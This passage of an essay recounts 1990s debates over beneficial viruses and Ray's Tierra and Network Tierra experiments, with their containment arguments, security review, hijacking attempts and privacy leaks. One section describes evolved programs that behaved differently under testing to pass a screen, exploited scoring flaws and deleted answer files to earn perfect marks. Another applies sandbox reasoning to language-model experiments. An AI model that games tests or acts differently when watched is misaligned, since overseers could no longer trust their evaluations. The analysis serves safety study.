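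The most damaging objection to the proposals was simply that a non-reproducing program can usually do the same job. Bontchev found that ordinary compression programs did better than the compression virus because they did not put a copy of the compressor in every file. He made the same point about a virus by Mark Ludwig, an independent writer on viruses, that encrypted a computer's disks to keep their contents private. It was practical only with its automatic spreading switched off, which made it just an encryption program. The maintenance virus respected administrators' wishes by entering only computers where they had placed a file permitting it. But each computer could already run its own scheduled cleanup, so copying a program around the network added work and risk for no gain.

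Having a virus ask permission before infecting a program did not fully solve the problem either. Bontchev imagined a virus on a hospital computer that controlled life-critical equipment. If the virus stopped an urgent program to ask permission to infect it, and no operator was there to answer, the patient could die. He also found that the compression virus someone had actually written gave users no way to refuse permanently.

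In his own design, a program would do nothing until an administrator invited it. A company would publish the program in an electronic archive with a digital signature, a code that lets anyone check who issued a file and whether it has changed. An administrator who wanted the program would post a signed invitation naming it and the computer it should enter. The nearest archive would send a copy, which would have to prove its identity before installing itself. The program would not alter other software, and its owner could order it to stop at any time.

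This design meets the objections about permission and largely meets those about control. If a legitimate supplier sends bad code, however, the design can only trace it to its source. Bontchev also saw no easy way to stop malicious programmers from citing respectable research as an excuse. The design depended on a secure system of signatures that was not yet in wide use.

The design works largely by removing what made viruses distinctive, since a program that goes only where someone has requested it is close to ordinary software delivery. Bontchev's most successful example was a system, already in use, that updated antivirus software across a company. When an employee's computer connected to the network, the system checked the version of the computer's scanner and offered a newer one. Employees who refused could not use the network. Bontchev called this a virus by Cohen's definition but conceded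 that most people would not. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011), an article on an antivirus company's site, observed that updating had come to work in much the way he described.

Other attempts ignored consent. In *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, Seltzer (2008) described Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through a security flaw to repair that flaw. Its purpose was useful, but it broke in as a hostile worm would, and Bontchev's rules would have excluded it.

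### Ludwig's case for studying wild viruses

Ludwig defended viruses as objects of science rather than as tools. He had a doctorate in physics and worked outside any university. According to Dibbell, antivirus researchers refused to share their collections with Ludwig, so he offered $25 for every virus someone sent to his bulletin board. In 1991 he published *The Little Black Book of Viruses*, which included the complete code of four nondestructive viruses, with warnings and instructions for keeping them contained.

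Two years later, in *Computer Viruses, Artificial Life, and Evolution*, Ludwig argued that wild viruses were the only form of artificial life not shaped by its creators' hopes. Artificial life researchers designed their simulated worlds to let lifelike things happen, but nobody had designed DOS, the operating system of most personal computers, for digital organisms. Anything lifelike that appeared in DOS could not have been put there by its designers.

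Ludwig's argument has some merit. Ray designed Tierra's instruction set to make mutations easier to survive, and a critic could reasonably ask how much of the result came from that choice. But people also designed viruses to spread, so Ludwig's argument removes the bias from the environment but not from the organism.

The argument also doesn't justify releasing a virus. DOS is the same operating system on an isolated computer, so an experimenter could observe viruses there. A few isolated machines would lack the real world's variety of users and software, but to study that variety with live viruses, a researcher would have to use other people's computers, and Spafford's demand for consent would apply.

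Dibbell reported that Ludwig also wrote a tool, the Darwinian Genetic Mutation Engine, that made an ordinary virus's disguise heritable. Polymorphic viruses generated a new disguise for every copy, but with Ludwig's tool, a copy that escaped a scanner could pass its disguise to its offspring. He published the full code, along with experiments in which the altered viruses easily evaded existing scanners.

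This was a working example of the threat in the recall argument, and it counts against Spafford's guess that an evolving virus would have to be larger than an operating system. The threat was narrower than in the argument, though, because only the virus's disguise evolved, within limits Ludwig had programmed, and what the virus did stayed the same. Dibbell described tests of the tool but no outbreak. Ludwig concluded from his experiments that Darwinian evolution could not by itself have produced life as we know it. That doesn't follow, because if small programs on a personal computer fail to become complex, the limits of the programs or of the computer could explain it.

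### Release and consent

Bontchev thought the dispute over whether viruses could be good was mainly about definitions. Cohen defined viruses broadly, while most of his opponents meant programs that spread without permission. If Bontchev was right, Cohen could say that some viruses were useful and Spafford could say that none were, without disagreeing about any particular program.

Cohen and Spafford both wanted experiments kept under control, and both accepted that some self-copying software might be useful if people agreed to run it. But they weighed the risks differently. Cohen thought that forbidding experiments left people ignorant of how attacks worked. Spafford was more worried that encouraging experiments would bring in people who could not control the programs they wrote.

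Artificial life researchers who used simulated computers were already close to Spafford's position. Dibbell reported that Ray had at first considered letting his programs evolve directly in a real computer's memory, but dropped the plan because they might escape. Ray built a simulated machine instead, which is very nearly what Spafford recommended. Spafford's paper is therefore a poor basis for opposing such experiments. He mainly criticized people who wrote viruses for ordinary computers and made them available to others.

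Everyone agreed that Ludwig's programs were viruses, so the dispute with him was not about definitions. He published them with warnings and did not call for anyone to release them, but Bontchev held that variants of many of them were spreading and causing real damage. An author's precautions do not contain a program once anyone can buy its code in a bookshop. Many virus writers accepted writing viruses but not releasing them. By 1995 the underground magazine 40Hex disapproved of people who released viruses, though it still published working ones. Its founder had given up writing them, telling Dibbell that it was wrong to "pollute" other people's computers with them.

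Later researchers set aside the 1990s disputes over whether such programs would escape and whether anyone would publish their code. In *Future Threats*, Aycock and Maurushat (2007) examined the ethics of building new threats in order to study them, but assumed from the start that neither would happen.

Consent is also harder to obtain for a program that evolves. Someone who agrees to run a maintenance program knows roughly what every copy will do, but later copies of an evolving program may do things that nobody has agreed to. Bontchev's signatures, which were meant to catch any accidental change in a copy, might have stopped the damaged Xerox worm, but they would not help here because they would also reject every mutant. An experimenter could instead ask people to approve the simulated computer, whose code stays the same while the programs inside it change. The value of their consent would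 then depend on how reliably the simulated computer kept those programs from reaching the real one.

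## Tierra: evolution inside a simulated computer

Thomas Ray did not originally plan to keep his evolving programs inside a simulated computer.

### The advice from Los Alamos

Ray was an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had spent fifteen years studying tropical rain forests. In *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993), he traced the idea to an evening around 1980, when a player at a Go club told him that a computer program could copy itself. He knew almost nothing about computers then, but about ten years later he taught himself how a processor and its memory work and wrote a self-reproducing program for a real machine.

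In late 1989, Ray planned to let such programs mutate and compete in the memory of an ordinary personal computer. The journalist Steven Levy described Ray's planned precautions in *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation* (1992). The computer would be connected to nothing and labeled "containment facility", and metal bars would cover its disk drive and its serial port, the socket for exchanging data with other equipment. Levy thought this left an obvious gap, since a careless or malicious person could still move the programs to one of the university's shared computers, from which they might reach the internet.

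Ray visited Los Alamos in October 1989. By Levy's account, Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer advised him to use a virtual machine instead of a real one. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, so Ray could invent a computer, simulate it on an existing one, and let the programs evolve there in a language that no real processor could execute.

With the simulator, the experiment's safety no longer depended on keeping the programs from getting out. If Ray had relied on metal bars, anyone who carried a program out would have had a working copy, but a program written in an invented language doesn't work outside its simulator.

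Ray remembered the visit differently. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that most of the group thought machine code was too brittle to evolve, and he presented the simulated computer as his answer to that problem. He didn't mention any advice about containment, so that part of the story relies on Levy's account. But containment was certainly one of Ray's motives. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), his main paper on Tierra, he called the threat of evolving viruses the "most urgent" reason for using a virtual machine.

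Early in 1990, Farmer and Belin wrote that all responsible researchers followed such a protocol. Ray's case partly supports them, because he was a newcomer and took the advice. It also shows how informal the protocol was, since a few months earlier Ray, a serious researcher, had been planning to work without a simulator. If Levy is right, a conversation with Farmer himself helped change Ray's mind. Farmer and Belin's claim is also hard to disprove because it covers only "responsible" researchers, and it applied to few people, since they noted that very few researchers were active in the field.

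Farmer and Belin gave the example of VENUS, Steen Rasmussen's mutating version of Core War. They called its copying programs robust but said the programs had not evolved beyond a fairly simple level. VENUS was therefore not much of a test of containment. Rasmussen wanted self-reproduction to arise by itself, whereas Ray planned to start with a program that could already copy itself and see what it turned into.

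### How Tierra works

Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") is a program that simulates a computer with a separate processor for each digital organism. Ray called the computer's memory the soup. In most of the work he described in 1991, the soup held 60,000 instructions.

Tierra's machine language has only 32 instructions. Core War's language has about ten, but they carry numbers such as memory addresses, and Ray calculated that counting every combination as a separate instruction gives about 10<sup>11</sup>. Tierra's instructions carry no numbers. An organism that needs a number builds it in its processor by flipping the lowest bit and shifting the bits to the left. Starting from 0, one flip gives 1, and two shifts turn that into 4.

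Without numbers, an instruction cannot specify the address to jump to. Ray used templates instead, an idea he took from biology, where molecules bind because their surfaces fit together. Two of the 32 instructions, NOP-0 and NOP-1, do nothing except form these patterns. If a jump instruction is followed by the pattern 0001, the simulator searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. If it finds no match within a set distance, it records an error and ignores the jump. A mutation that would crash a real computer therefore only delays a Tierran organism slightly. Code can also still work after it has moved, because jumps don't depend on fixed addresses.

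Each organism can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block it requests for its offspring, but it can read and execute other organisms' code. Ray compared this to a cell membrane that lets some things through.

The "slicer" gives each organism a short turn on the real processor. If all turns are the same length, small organisms have an advantage because they finish copying themselves sooner. Ray could remove that advantage by making the length of each turn proportional to the organism's size.

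When the memory is about 80% full, the "reaper" starts making room for new organisms by removing whichever one is at the top of a list. Newborns enter at the bottom and rise as others die. An organism that causes an error moves up a place, unless the one above it has caused more errors. One that successfully executes either of two difficult instructions can move down. Faulty programs therefore tend to die sooner, but the others eventually reach the top too. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory without erasing its code.

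Variation came from three sources:

- The simulator flipped a random bit somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions executed.
- It flipped a bit in a copy for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. For an organism 80 instructions long, that is an error in roughly one copy out of every 12 to 31.
- It occasionally executed an instruction slightly wrong, for example by adding two instead of one.

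### The run of 3 January 1990

Ray's first organism, the "ancestor", was 80 instructions long, and 48 of those only formed templates. It found the templates that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its size, and requested a block of memory that big. Then it called a routine that copied its instructions into the block one at a time, and released the copy as a new organism. The first copy took 839 steps, and each later one took 813.

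Ray had written the ancestor only to test the simulator, and he expected to spend years on better designs. On the night of 3 January 1990, he started it on a laptop in his bedroom. The laptop executed about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, fast enough for some 375 of the ancestor's descendants to fill the memory in about two minutes.

Levy described how Ray watched mutants 79 instructions long appear on a bar chart of organism sizes and overtake the 80-instruction organisms. Then a bar for organisms of only 45 instructions began to grow. Ray thought an organism needed at least sixty-odd instructions to copy itself, so these had to be parasites that relied on other organisms to reproduce.

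Ray worked out how a single mutation could produce a parasite. The ancestor's copying routine began with the template 1100, and the template 1110 marked the organism's end. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 changed 1100 to 1110. An organism with this mutation located its own end at the start of its copying routine, calculated its size as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine. But when the offspring called for one, the simulator searched for the nearest match, and if an 80-instruction organism was close enough, it found the routine there. The parasite then used its neighbor's code to copy itself, and did so faster because it was shorter.

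The parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they took up space. As hosts became scarce, more parasites failed to find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. Then parasite-resistant hosts spread. According to Levy, they no longer left a record in the processor of their size and location, and a parasite that ran their code lost track of its own size and location. The hosts had to measure themselves again for every copy, but the protection was worth the time. Later parasites got around this defense by measuring themselves again too.

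Ray tested the resistance by placing parasites among hosts. When he put a 45-instruction parasite between two organisms of a resistant 79-instruction type, its descendants soon died out, but among ancestors they survived indefinitely. Of 15 parasite types with 51 instructions, only one could persist alongside the resistant hosts.

### What evolved in longer runs

In longer runs, some hosts began to exploit their parasites. Such a host let a parasite use its copying routine once, then replaced the parasite's record of its size and location with the host's, so that the parasite's processor made copies of the host from then on. Levy reported that parasites died out in one run after about 550 million instructions. The surviving hosts evolved into 61-instruction organisms that could reproduce only next to their own kind, because each relied on code at the end of its neighbor. Eventually a 27-instruction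 organism appeared that fitted between two of these and took over the processor as control passed from one to the other.

The simulator's "genebank," as Ray called it, saved successful new genotypes to disk. Over several days it collected more than 29,000 self-reproducing genotypes in over 300 sizes. One run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 sizes, but only 367 of them ever had five or more members at once.

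The totals measure how varied the organisms were, not how capable. The organisms improved mainly in efficiency. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, reported that organisms able to reproduce alone shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight, and that the smallest copied itself in 146 steps instead of 839. Some longer organisms gained speed by copying two or three instructions on each pass through the loop. In long runs that favored no particular size, organisms jumped from around 80 instructions to between 400 and 800, and by 1991 Ray had not seen them grow substantially larger. The behaviors he described were all ways of copying or of interfering with another organism's copying, and none resembled reasoning.

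Two of these results matter for safety. The 22-instruction organism was about a third of the smallest size Ray had thought possible, so even the system's designer misjudged what it could produce. And when he switched off mutation to stop evolution, it continued, because parasites copied inaccurately and mixed code from different organisms. He wrote that he was "no longer in control", although he could still stop the simulator.

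### "Only data"

Ray argued that Tierra's organisms were contained because a real processor cannot execute their instructions. An organism runs only where a copy of the simulator runs it. On any other computer it is data, no more dangerous than a word processor's text file. The argument also depends on the simulator staying the same while the organisms change, because otherwise they might evolve a way out.

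Ray became more emphatic over the years, although his reason did not change. By 1994 he was writing that the organisms "can not escape", and in *The Virtual Machine* (1996) he promised "absolute security". The same argument reached the public through Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine, which repeated the comparison with a text file.

The comparison to a word processor slightly understates the risk, because Tierra acts on the contents of its organisms, millions of times an hour, rather than just displaying them. The real processor executes only the simulator's code, but the organisms largely determine which parts of that code run and with what values. If the simulator failed to check that an address was inside the soup before writing to it, an organism could alter something outside it.

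For an organism to escape, the altered memory would also have to contain working machine code that could copy itself, and the real processor would have to reach that code. Tierra's organisms were poorly equipped to produce it because they copied instructions with 32 possible values, while a byte of real machine code has 256. A crash would be far more likely, and since a crash ends the run, the organism responsible would leave no descendants. Smaller faults would be more likely to shape evolution. An organism that got extra processor time from a bug, or used one to avoid the reaper, would leave more offspring, and this behavior would spread through the population.

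### Evolved programs and badly written rules

Evolved programs do find such faults. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), to which Ray contributed, collects 32 accounts of evolution producing something the experimenters did not expect.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so that he could study how they coped with high mutation rates. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. After Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed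 the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each family line reproduced in the normal environment.

This result is a warning for anyone who hopes to screen evolved programs for dangerous behavior. The organisms evolved to behave differently in the test, without anyone designing them to, because the test removed those that didn't.

In other cases, programs evolved to raise a score. A program for a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board learned to make moves extremely far away, and its opponents crashed because they ran out of memory representing the board. A simulated system for stopping aircraft on a carrier produced forces so large that the number overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking. A program that was supposed to use little processor time slept instead of doing its work.

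None of these programs escaped, since none copied itself to another computer or ran anywhere its experimenter had not put it. The tic-tac-toe player made legal moves, and the braking system changed a number inside its own simulation. These programs exploited flaws in the rules for judging success, whereas containment depends on which parts of the real computer a program can affect.

One case did affect a real disk. Researchers were evolving repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave it and all its competitors perfect marks. Tierra's organisms had no instruction for deleting files, so the case supports Ray's decision to use an invented machine. The deletion gave the candidate no advantage over its competitors, so the case also shows that one accident can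 cause damage even if evolution has not favored the behavior.

These accounts cannot show how common such exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. Tierra also had no score to exploit, so the use of a fault in its simulator would spread through the population only if it helped organisms make more copies of themselves.

### People who carry or translate the code

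Outside the simulator, a Tierra organism was only data, but anyone with a copy of Tierra could run it. Ray gave Tierra away over the internet, and by 1996 it worked on most kinds of computer, including Windows, Macintosh and Unix machines. An organism could therefore run in many places, although somebody would have to load it there, and it would still be inside a simulator.

Someone determined to cause trouble could put the simulator into a virus. The organisms would then evolve wherever the virus spread. Every step of Ray's argument would still be true, because his point is that the organisms can run only inside the simulator, which doesn't restrict where the simulator goes. However, such a virus would be fairly easy to catch, because it would be large and the simulator's code, which does not evolve, would give a scanner a fixed pattern to look for.

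Someone could also translate an organism into real machine code. Ray had done the reverse when he turned his original self-reproducing program into Tierra's language. But an evolved organism depends on template searches, memory protection and the reaper, which a translator would have to replace. A parasite would also need its hosts. Ray made a similar point in *The Virtual Machine*, where he took a milder view of the danger than he had in 1991. Programs that evolved on a specially modified real computer might spread to other computers of the same type, he wrote, but they would probably not evolve there, or even reproduce, unless those computers had the same modifications.

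A virus writer would have gained little from Tierra. Its organisms had no way to find files or move between computers, and anyone skilled enough to translate one to run on a real computer could more easily have written an ordinary virus.

### What the experiment lets out

An experiment has to let out some information for anyone to learn from it. Tierra drew charts on the screen, and the genebank wrote files whose contents depended on what had evolved.

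Files like these are safe as long as the programs that read and write them can handle anything evolution produces, including things the designer didn't expect. Ray's genebank names gave an organism's size in four digits, as in 0080aaa for the ancestor. But in one run that favored large organisms, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions, which takes five digits. There is no sign that this caused trouble, though in a carelessly written program, a number too long for its space can overwrite whatever is stored next to it.

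Ray also wanted people to take evolved code out of the simulated computer deliberately, because he saw evolution as a possible way to produce complex software. IBM gave him a $15,000 prize for his work. The "only data" argument covers only accidental escape. Anyone who used evolved code would have to judge whether it was safe, and the code could be very hard to read. Ray said that one efficient organism was written in a "mixed-up but functional style that no human would use". Ofria's experience suggests that testing would not always show whether the code was safe.

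People kept changing the simulator, although it did not itself evolve. By 1994 Ray had compared four instruction sets and added instructions that let an organism use several processors at once. A safety check on one version would not automatically apply to the next, especially not to the version he was planning for thousands of networked computers.

### The same argument in 2026

Kumar and colleagues made essentially the same argument about their language-model experiments with Core War. They wrote that Core War programs run on an artificial machine in an artificial language, so it is "impossible" for the generated code to execute outside the sandbox. They also stressed that Core War can in principle carry out any computation. This does not weaken the containment, because the programs can still write only to the game's own memory.

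The argument does not cover the language model, which worked outside the sandbox. This hardly mattered because the model was only asked to write and revise programs in Core War's language. The argument would be much less reassuring if the model could also run ordinary code or use a network.

People can use what they learn from the game outside the sandbox, even if the programs cannot leave it. In their longer runs, Kumar and colleagues required each new program to compete against all the earlier winners. The programs became better against human-written opponents they had never met, and one beat 80% of them. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as different as before. This suggests that some strategies work well however they are coded, and people can reuse a strategy without copying any code.

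Kumar and colleagues suggested using their method to find both weaknesses in real software and defenses. This would require working with code that real computers can run, and so giving up the protection of an invented language, which Langton and Farmer had recommended to Ray.

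## Network Tierra: the security review and the internet trial

On a single computer, Tierra's organisms had evolved to copy themselves faster and to exploit one another, but most had stayed small. By 1994 Ray was proposing to link copies of Tierra on thousands of volunteers' computers and let the organisms move among them over the internet. He called this a "biodiversity reserve", after the rain forest reserves he was trying to protect in Costa Rica.

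### Why Ray wanted a network

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, attributed the organisms' simplicity to their environment. In a single computer's memory, an organism only had to copy itself, so extra code was a handicap unless it brought some benefit.

On a network, Tierra would run in the background and use only the processor time that each computer's owner left idle. The amount of idle time would differ between machines and change from hour to hour, usually rising at night. An organism that could find idle machines and send its offspring there might gain more than it lost by carrying the additional code this required. Ray imagined organisms migrating around the planet to stay on the dark side. But if they all picked the same machine, each would get very little processor time, so they would also have to respond to one another.

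Ray expected these interactions to produce most of the complexity. He gave the example of the rain forest that grows on white sand. Its physical surroundings are little more than sand, air, water and sunlight, yet it has hundreds of thousands of species because most of them have adapted to other species. His model for the project was the Cambrian explosion, the sudden spread of large, many-celled life about 600 million years ago, after some three billion years of single cells. Ray estimated that a single computer complex enough to set off something similar would cost $300 million, according to the California Academy of Sciences, while the idle time on volunteers' computers was free.

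Ray also argued that evolution might work better in computers than in nature. He imagined showing a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water to silicon robots that had never seen carbon-based life, and asking whether it could be made into a computer. The robots would see no point in trying. Yet evolution made the human brain from such materials, so Ray thought it should do at least as well in a medium built for processing information. But a medium that suits programs written by people may not suit evolution, as the brittleness of ordinary machine code had already suggested. Ray (1998) conceded that the digital medium might never support evolution as rich as nature's.

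### How the organisms would move

Agnès Charrel, a trainee at ATR, the Japanese research institute where Ray was then working, helped write the first network code. *Tierra Network Version* (Charrel, 1995) describes it as a virtual computer network running on a real one. An organism could not itself send anything over the internet. When it executed an instruction to move, the simulator sent the organism's code to a Tierra server, a copy of Tierra on another machine, which put the code into its own simulated memory. The software that carried the messages did not evolve.

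*Network Tierra FAQ* explains that when an organism requested an address to move to, the simulator changed it to the closest match among the participating machines. Even a mutated request therefore led to a participating machine. The closest match was the address with the fewest different bits. Real addresses had 32 bits, but a four-bit example works the same way. If the participants are 0011 and 1110 and an organism requests 1111, it goes to 1110, which differs in one bit, rather than 0011, which differs in two.

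The list itself was less strict, because in the version Ray tested, a server added any unknown machine that sent it a message. This did not give the organisms a way out, since a computer without Tierra could do nothing with them. But the address rule would not stop someone from joining with an altered server.

Ray also promised hard limits on how much each organism could send, since mutants might otherwise flood the network. If the traffic was still too heavy, he planned to penalize organisms for using the network, giving an advantage to those that used it less.

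### Was it like mail?

To reassure people, Ray compared Tierra with the mail program on every internet computer. Mail programs carry messages from people, who are "beyond control" and sometimes malicious, but he wrote that the messages cause no problems because they are just data. He argued that Tierra's messages would come from wild organisms, but the software carrying them would be as well behaved as the mail program.

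The internet worm of 1988, however, had already got into some computers through sendmail, a widely used mail program. Many sites had left on a debugging feature that let the sender of a message supply commands for the receiving computer to execute. The worm also sent another program a request too long for the space set aside for it. The excess overwrote neighboring memory, and the computer executed part of the request. In both cases, a weakness in the receiving computer allowed data to run as a program.

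Whether a message is harmless therefore depends on the program that receives it as much as on the message itself. Harmlessness was harder to show for Tierra than for mail, because a Tierra server ran the organisms it received and had to handle everything they might do.

In Ray's first network tests, in May 1996, four linked machines ran for five days with mutation switched off. On 27 May his team started another test with mutation on, and it soon crashed with segmentation violations, the error an operating system reports when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use. Mutation had put the whole instruction set to use, including new, untested instructions, several of which had bugs. The team needed about two weeks to fix them.

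No organism escaped, and crashing the simulator falls far short of escaping from it. Robert Morris had designed his worm's messages to exploit particular weaknesses, whereas mutations are random. But the crash shows that organisms could make the simulator do something its programmers had not intended, a possibility the comparison with mail had left out.

### Shimomura's review

Ray announced in his proposal that Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, had hired an independent specialist to review the project's security. The specialist was Tsutomu Shimomura, famous for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick. He led the discussion of security at the first Tierra workshop in 1995.

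The workshop report lists eleven participants. Most were there to work on Tierra or on Avida, which Charles Ofria and Titus Brown represented. Ray drafted the report and revised it after comments from eight of the others. Shimomura was not one of the eight, so the report is Ray's account of the review, and Shimomura might have described it differently.

Shimomura began by distinguishing three things that people tend to confuse: what they want a system to do and prevent, what they believe its design and code do, and what it does when tested. Testing matters because it can be very hard to prove that a system works as intended.

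Shimomura understood Tierra in general terms but not in detail. Ray (1995) wrote in *A network experiment* that he had asked institutions for computers mainly to give Shimomura a running network to experiment on. Seven institutions offered 130 machines, but Shimomura decided not to experiment on them during the workshop.

Everyone at the security review agreed that escape was not a security issue. They knew it was the most common fear about the project, but dismissed it as a "Terminator 2 / Jurassic Park scenario" because the organisms could live only in the network of virtual machines. Their agreement carries some weight because it included a specialist with no stake in Tierra. But they were reasoning from the design, as Farmer and Belin had done about Core War, and mutation did not expose the bugs in the code until a year later.

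Shimomura was more concerned about people than about organisms. He raised two problems that were specific to Tierra.

### Could someone take over the reserve?

The first concern was that a large Tierra network would be a general-purpose computer, perhaps the largest in the world, and outsiders might want to use it. Shimomura suggested that a hacker could design an organism that outcompeted the wild ones while doing a calculation for its owner. The organism would spread by itself and might even evolve to calculate better. Workshop participants compared this to cutting down a rain forest to plant bananas, or to plant cocaine if the calculation was for breaking codes.

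Ray did not think that planting an organism to perform a calculation would work. He compared it to planting bananas in a rain forest, where they die. The calculation would be a burden that the organism's wild competitors did not carry, so either selection would remove the organism or its descendants would lose the code for the calculation.

Some participants thought a talented programmer could write an organism that lasted long enough. Their objection is a good one, because the hijacker does not need to win permanently. Suppose a planted organism takes 10% longer to copy itself than the wild ones. While it doubles ten times, they double eleven times, so its numbers fall by half relative to theirs. If it starts with half the population, it needs a hundred doublings to fall to about a thousandth. A short calculation might be finished by then. (A mutation that deleted the extra code would shorten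 the time available, because the descendants would copy themselves as fast as the wild organisms.)

Ray then suggested a way around his own objection. Someone could set up fake servers and keep flooding the network with planted organisms, so it wouldn't matter how badly they competed. Everybody agreed that this would be difficult but possible. They thought the project should probably develop tools to recognize a flood. A single planted organism would be much harder to detect, though its owner would have to collect the results somehow, which might leave a pattern in the messages.

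Manor Askenazi, a participant in the second workshop, tried the more elegant method. According to Ray (1996), in *Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra*, Askenazi first released very fast copiers that were meant to displace the wild organisms and then kill themselves, leaving empty memory for organisms that carried his own code. The plan failed because copiers that didn't kill themselves left more descendants than those that did, so the suicidal behavior evolved away before the copiers had finished displacing the wild organisms.

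This supports Ray's view that selection removes behavior that serves someone else. But Askenazi had tried only one approach, and he had deliberately avoided flooding. As Ray (1996) noted in *Simon Fraser's independent MacTierra*, Askenazi could also run such experiments on MacTierra, a separate program that Simon Fraser had written from a published description of Tierra. An attacker could therefore practice in private before trying the real network.

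### What the organisms could learn about users

Shimomura's second concern was privacy. To find idle machines, organisms needed to know how fast Tierra was running on each one, and Tierra slowed down when someone was using the computer. Anyone who could read the speeds could guess when people were at their desks. The workshop participants decided to describe both this risk and the risk of hijacking in Tierra's documentation, so that users could decide for themselves.

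Later changes made the leak worse. In December 1996 Ray's team made Tierra sleep for twenty minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse, to avoid annoying users. A sleeping machine showed up as having a speed of zero. Over 48 hours the team collected 504,589 speed readings from the network, and 37% of them were zero. The team's graphs of individual machines showed which ones people used constantly and which they hardly touched.

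The team wanted this information for science, and there is no sign that anyone misused it. Still, Shimomura had seen a real problem from a general description of the system. The organisms got the data as the design intended, without any of them escaping.

### Taking useful organisms out

If evolution went well, Ray planned to let people remove organisms from the reserve and turn them into products. Biologists would explore the network and capture any organism that did something useful. They would breed it, perhaps add code written by hand, and then "neuter" it so that it could no longer reproduce. Ray thought the most likely products were programs that navigated networks for users.

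Neutering and the absence of mutations would stop the product from evolving on a customer's computer. But Ray added that someone might translate it into code that ran directly on real machines, to make it faster. His main safety argument, that no real processor could execute an organism's instructions, would then no longer apply. The translator could add checks to keep the program within its own memory, but these would cancel some of the speed gained.

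Safety would then depend mostly on neutering the programs, and somebody would have to be sure that the neutering had succeeded. Ray did not think people needed to verify the code. He wrote that the owner of a guard dog cannot inspect its brain but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Such observations are reasonable evidence that a program does its job, but, as Ofria's experiment showed, an evolved program may behave differently outside the test.

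### The trial on the internet

Danny Hillis, whose company Thinking Machines had supported Ray's work, thought the main obstacle would be persuading people to take part. He told Dibbell that it was "more of a political issue than a technical issue". He predicted that people would be reluctant to give up even idle processor time, because that meant handing some control of their computers to a program that served its own ends.

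At first, technical problems held the project back. In June 1996, more than 90% of the organisms that moved between machines disappeared on the way, even within one building's network. The organisms soon evolved to stay where they were. At Askenazi's suggestion, Ray added an "apocalypse" that periodically killed everything on a machine, so only organisms that sent offspring elsewhere could survive for long. Joseph Hart, who worked on the network software, had largely solved the problem of lost organisms by October.

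A test in December 1996 linked about 140 machines at universities and research institutes in Japan, the United States, Belgium, Britain and Switzerland. Further tests followed almost continuously until 14 February 1997, when someone complained that Tierra was flooding the network with messages. The team went back to running Tierra inside ATR while they looked for the cause.

The reviewers found several problems. Organisms could request another machine's speed, and they were supposed to do so only when their information was old. If a mutation damaged the part of the program that judged the information's age, the organism kept sending requests. In some early runs the volume of requests had grown a hundredfold or even a thousandfold. Ray had already increased the processor time deducted for each request from one unit to ten, as his proposal had suggested, but bursts of requests still occurred.

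A bug in the receiving software made bursts of messages worse. If a burst filled a server's queue, the server stopped accepting messages. The next apocalypse killed its organisms, and no new ones could arrive to replace them. Tierra left one virtual processor running through the random contents of the memory, where on average one in every 64 instructions executed sent another request. This could continue for 24 hours. The team fixed the bug and removed the request instruction from Tierra's language.

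Other bursts came from organisms that moved around unusually often. Ray wondered whether some had evolved to live almost entirely in transit, leaving each machine before Tierra could remove them. To test this, he wrote a 16-byte organism that only jumped to a random machine, and released 400 copies on a network of four computers. They were gone in less than ten minutes, so he concluded that such organisms were probably not responsible for the bursts.

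The largest run Ray recorded, in May 1997, had 156 machines. In a full-scale test that August, even Tierra's normal traffic overloaded the connections of some sites and made up as much as half of all traffic at others. The team decided to send all movement between sites through a server that would measure and limit it. Ray had promised limits on traffic in 1995, but those in use during the trial had not protected the sites.

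These floods are the only harm to outsiders that Ray described. He reported no organism running outside Tierra and no takeover by a hacker. The organisms therefore stayed contained throughout the trial, which used a modest number of computers run by cooperative institutions. The trial provides little evidence of how well the system would have resisted a determined attacker, because there is no sign that one tried.

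The trial did not fully test Hillis's prediction either, because the team never got as far as inviting thousands of volunteers. Institutions were generous with their machines, but individual users were less so. After one run in November 1996, two of them asked the team to take Tierra off their computers. Ray suspected that they had become alarmed when they saw the processor working at full load, although Tierra was not noticeably slowing anything down. Hillis had expected something close to this reaction, but the traffic held up the trial more than anyone's reluctance did.

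### Did complexity grow?

Ray measured complexity by counting cell types. An organism on the network could have several virtual processors running different parts of its code at once, and he called each processor a cell. Two cells were of different types if they executed different sets of instructions. From January 1997, the organism he started with had two cells for copying and eight for sensing.

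Each sensing cell looked up a different machine, and the cells then compared their results in pairs until one machine was left. They preferred the machine with the most processor speed per organism. For example, a machine that runs 9,000 instructions a second and holds 300 organisms gives each organism 30 instructions a second. A machine that runs 6,000 and holds 100 gives each one 60, so the organism would send its offspring there.

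For a long time, the organisms lost their sensing code as they evolved. In the tests of November and December 1996, which used an earlier and simpler design, the code decayed and then vanished, leaving organisms that only copied themselves. In the December run they scattered their offspring at random, the opposite of what Ray had hoped for. He thought users' habits might be too erratic for sensing to help, in which case guessing would work as well as any other strategy.

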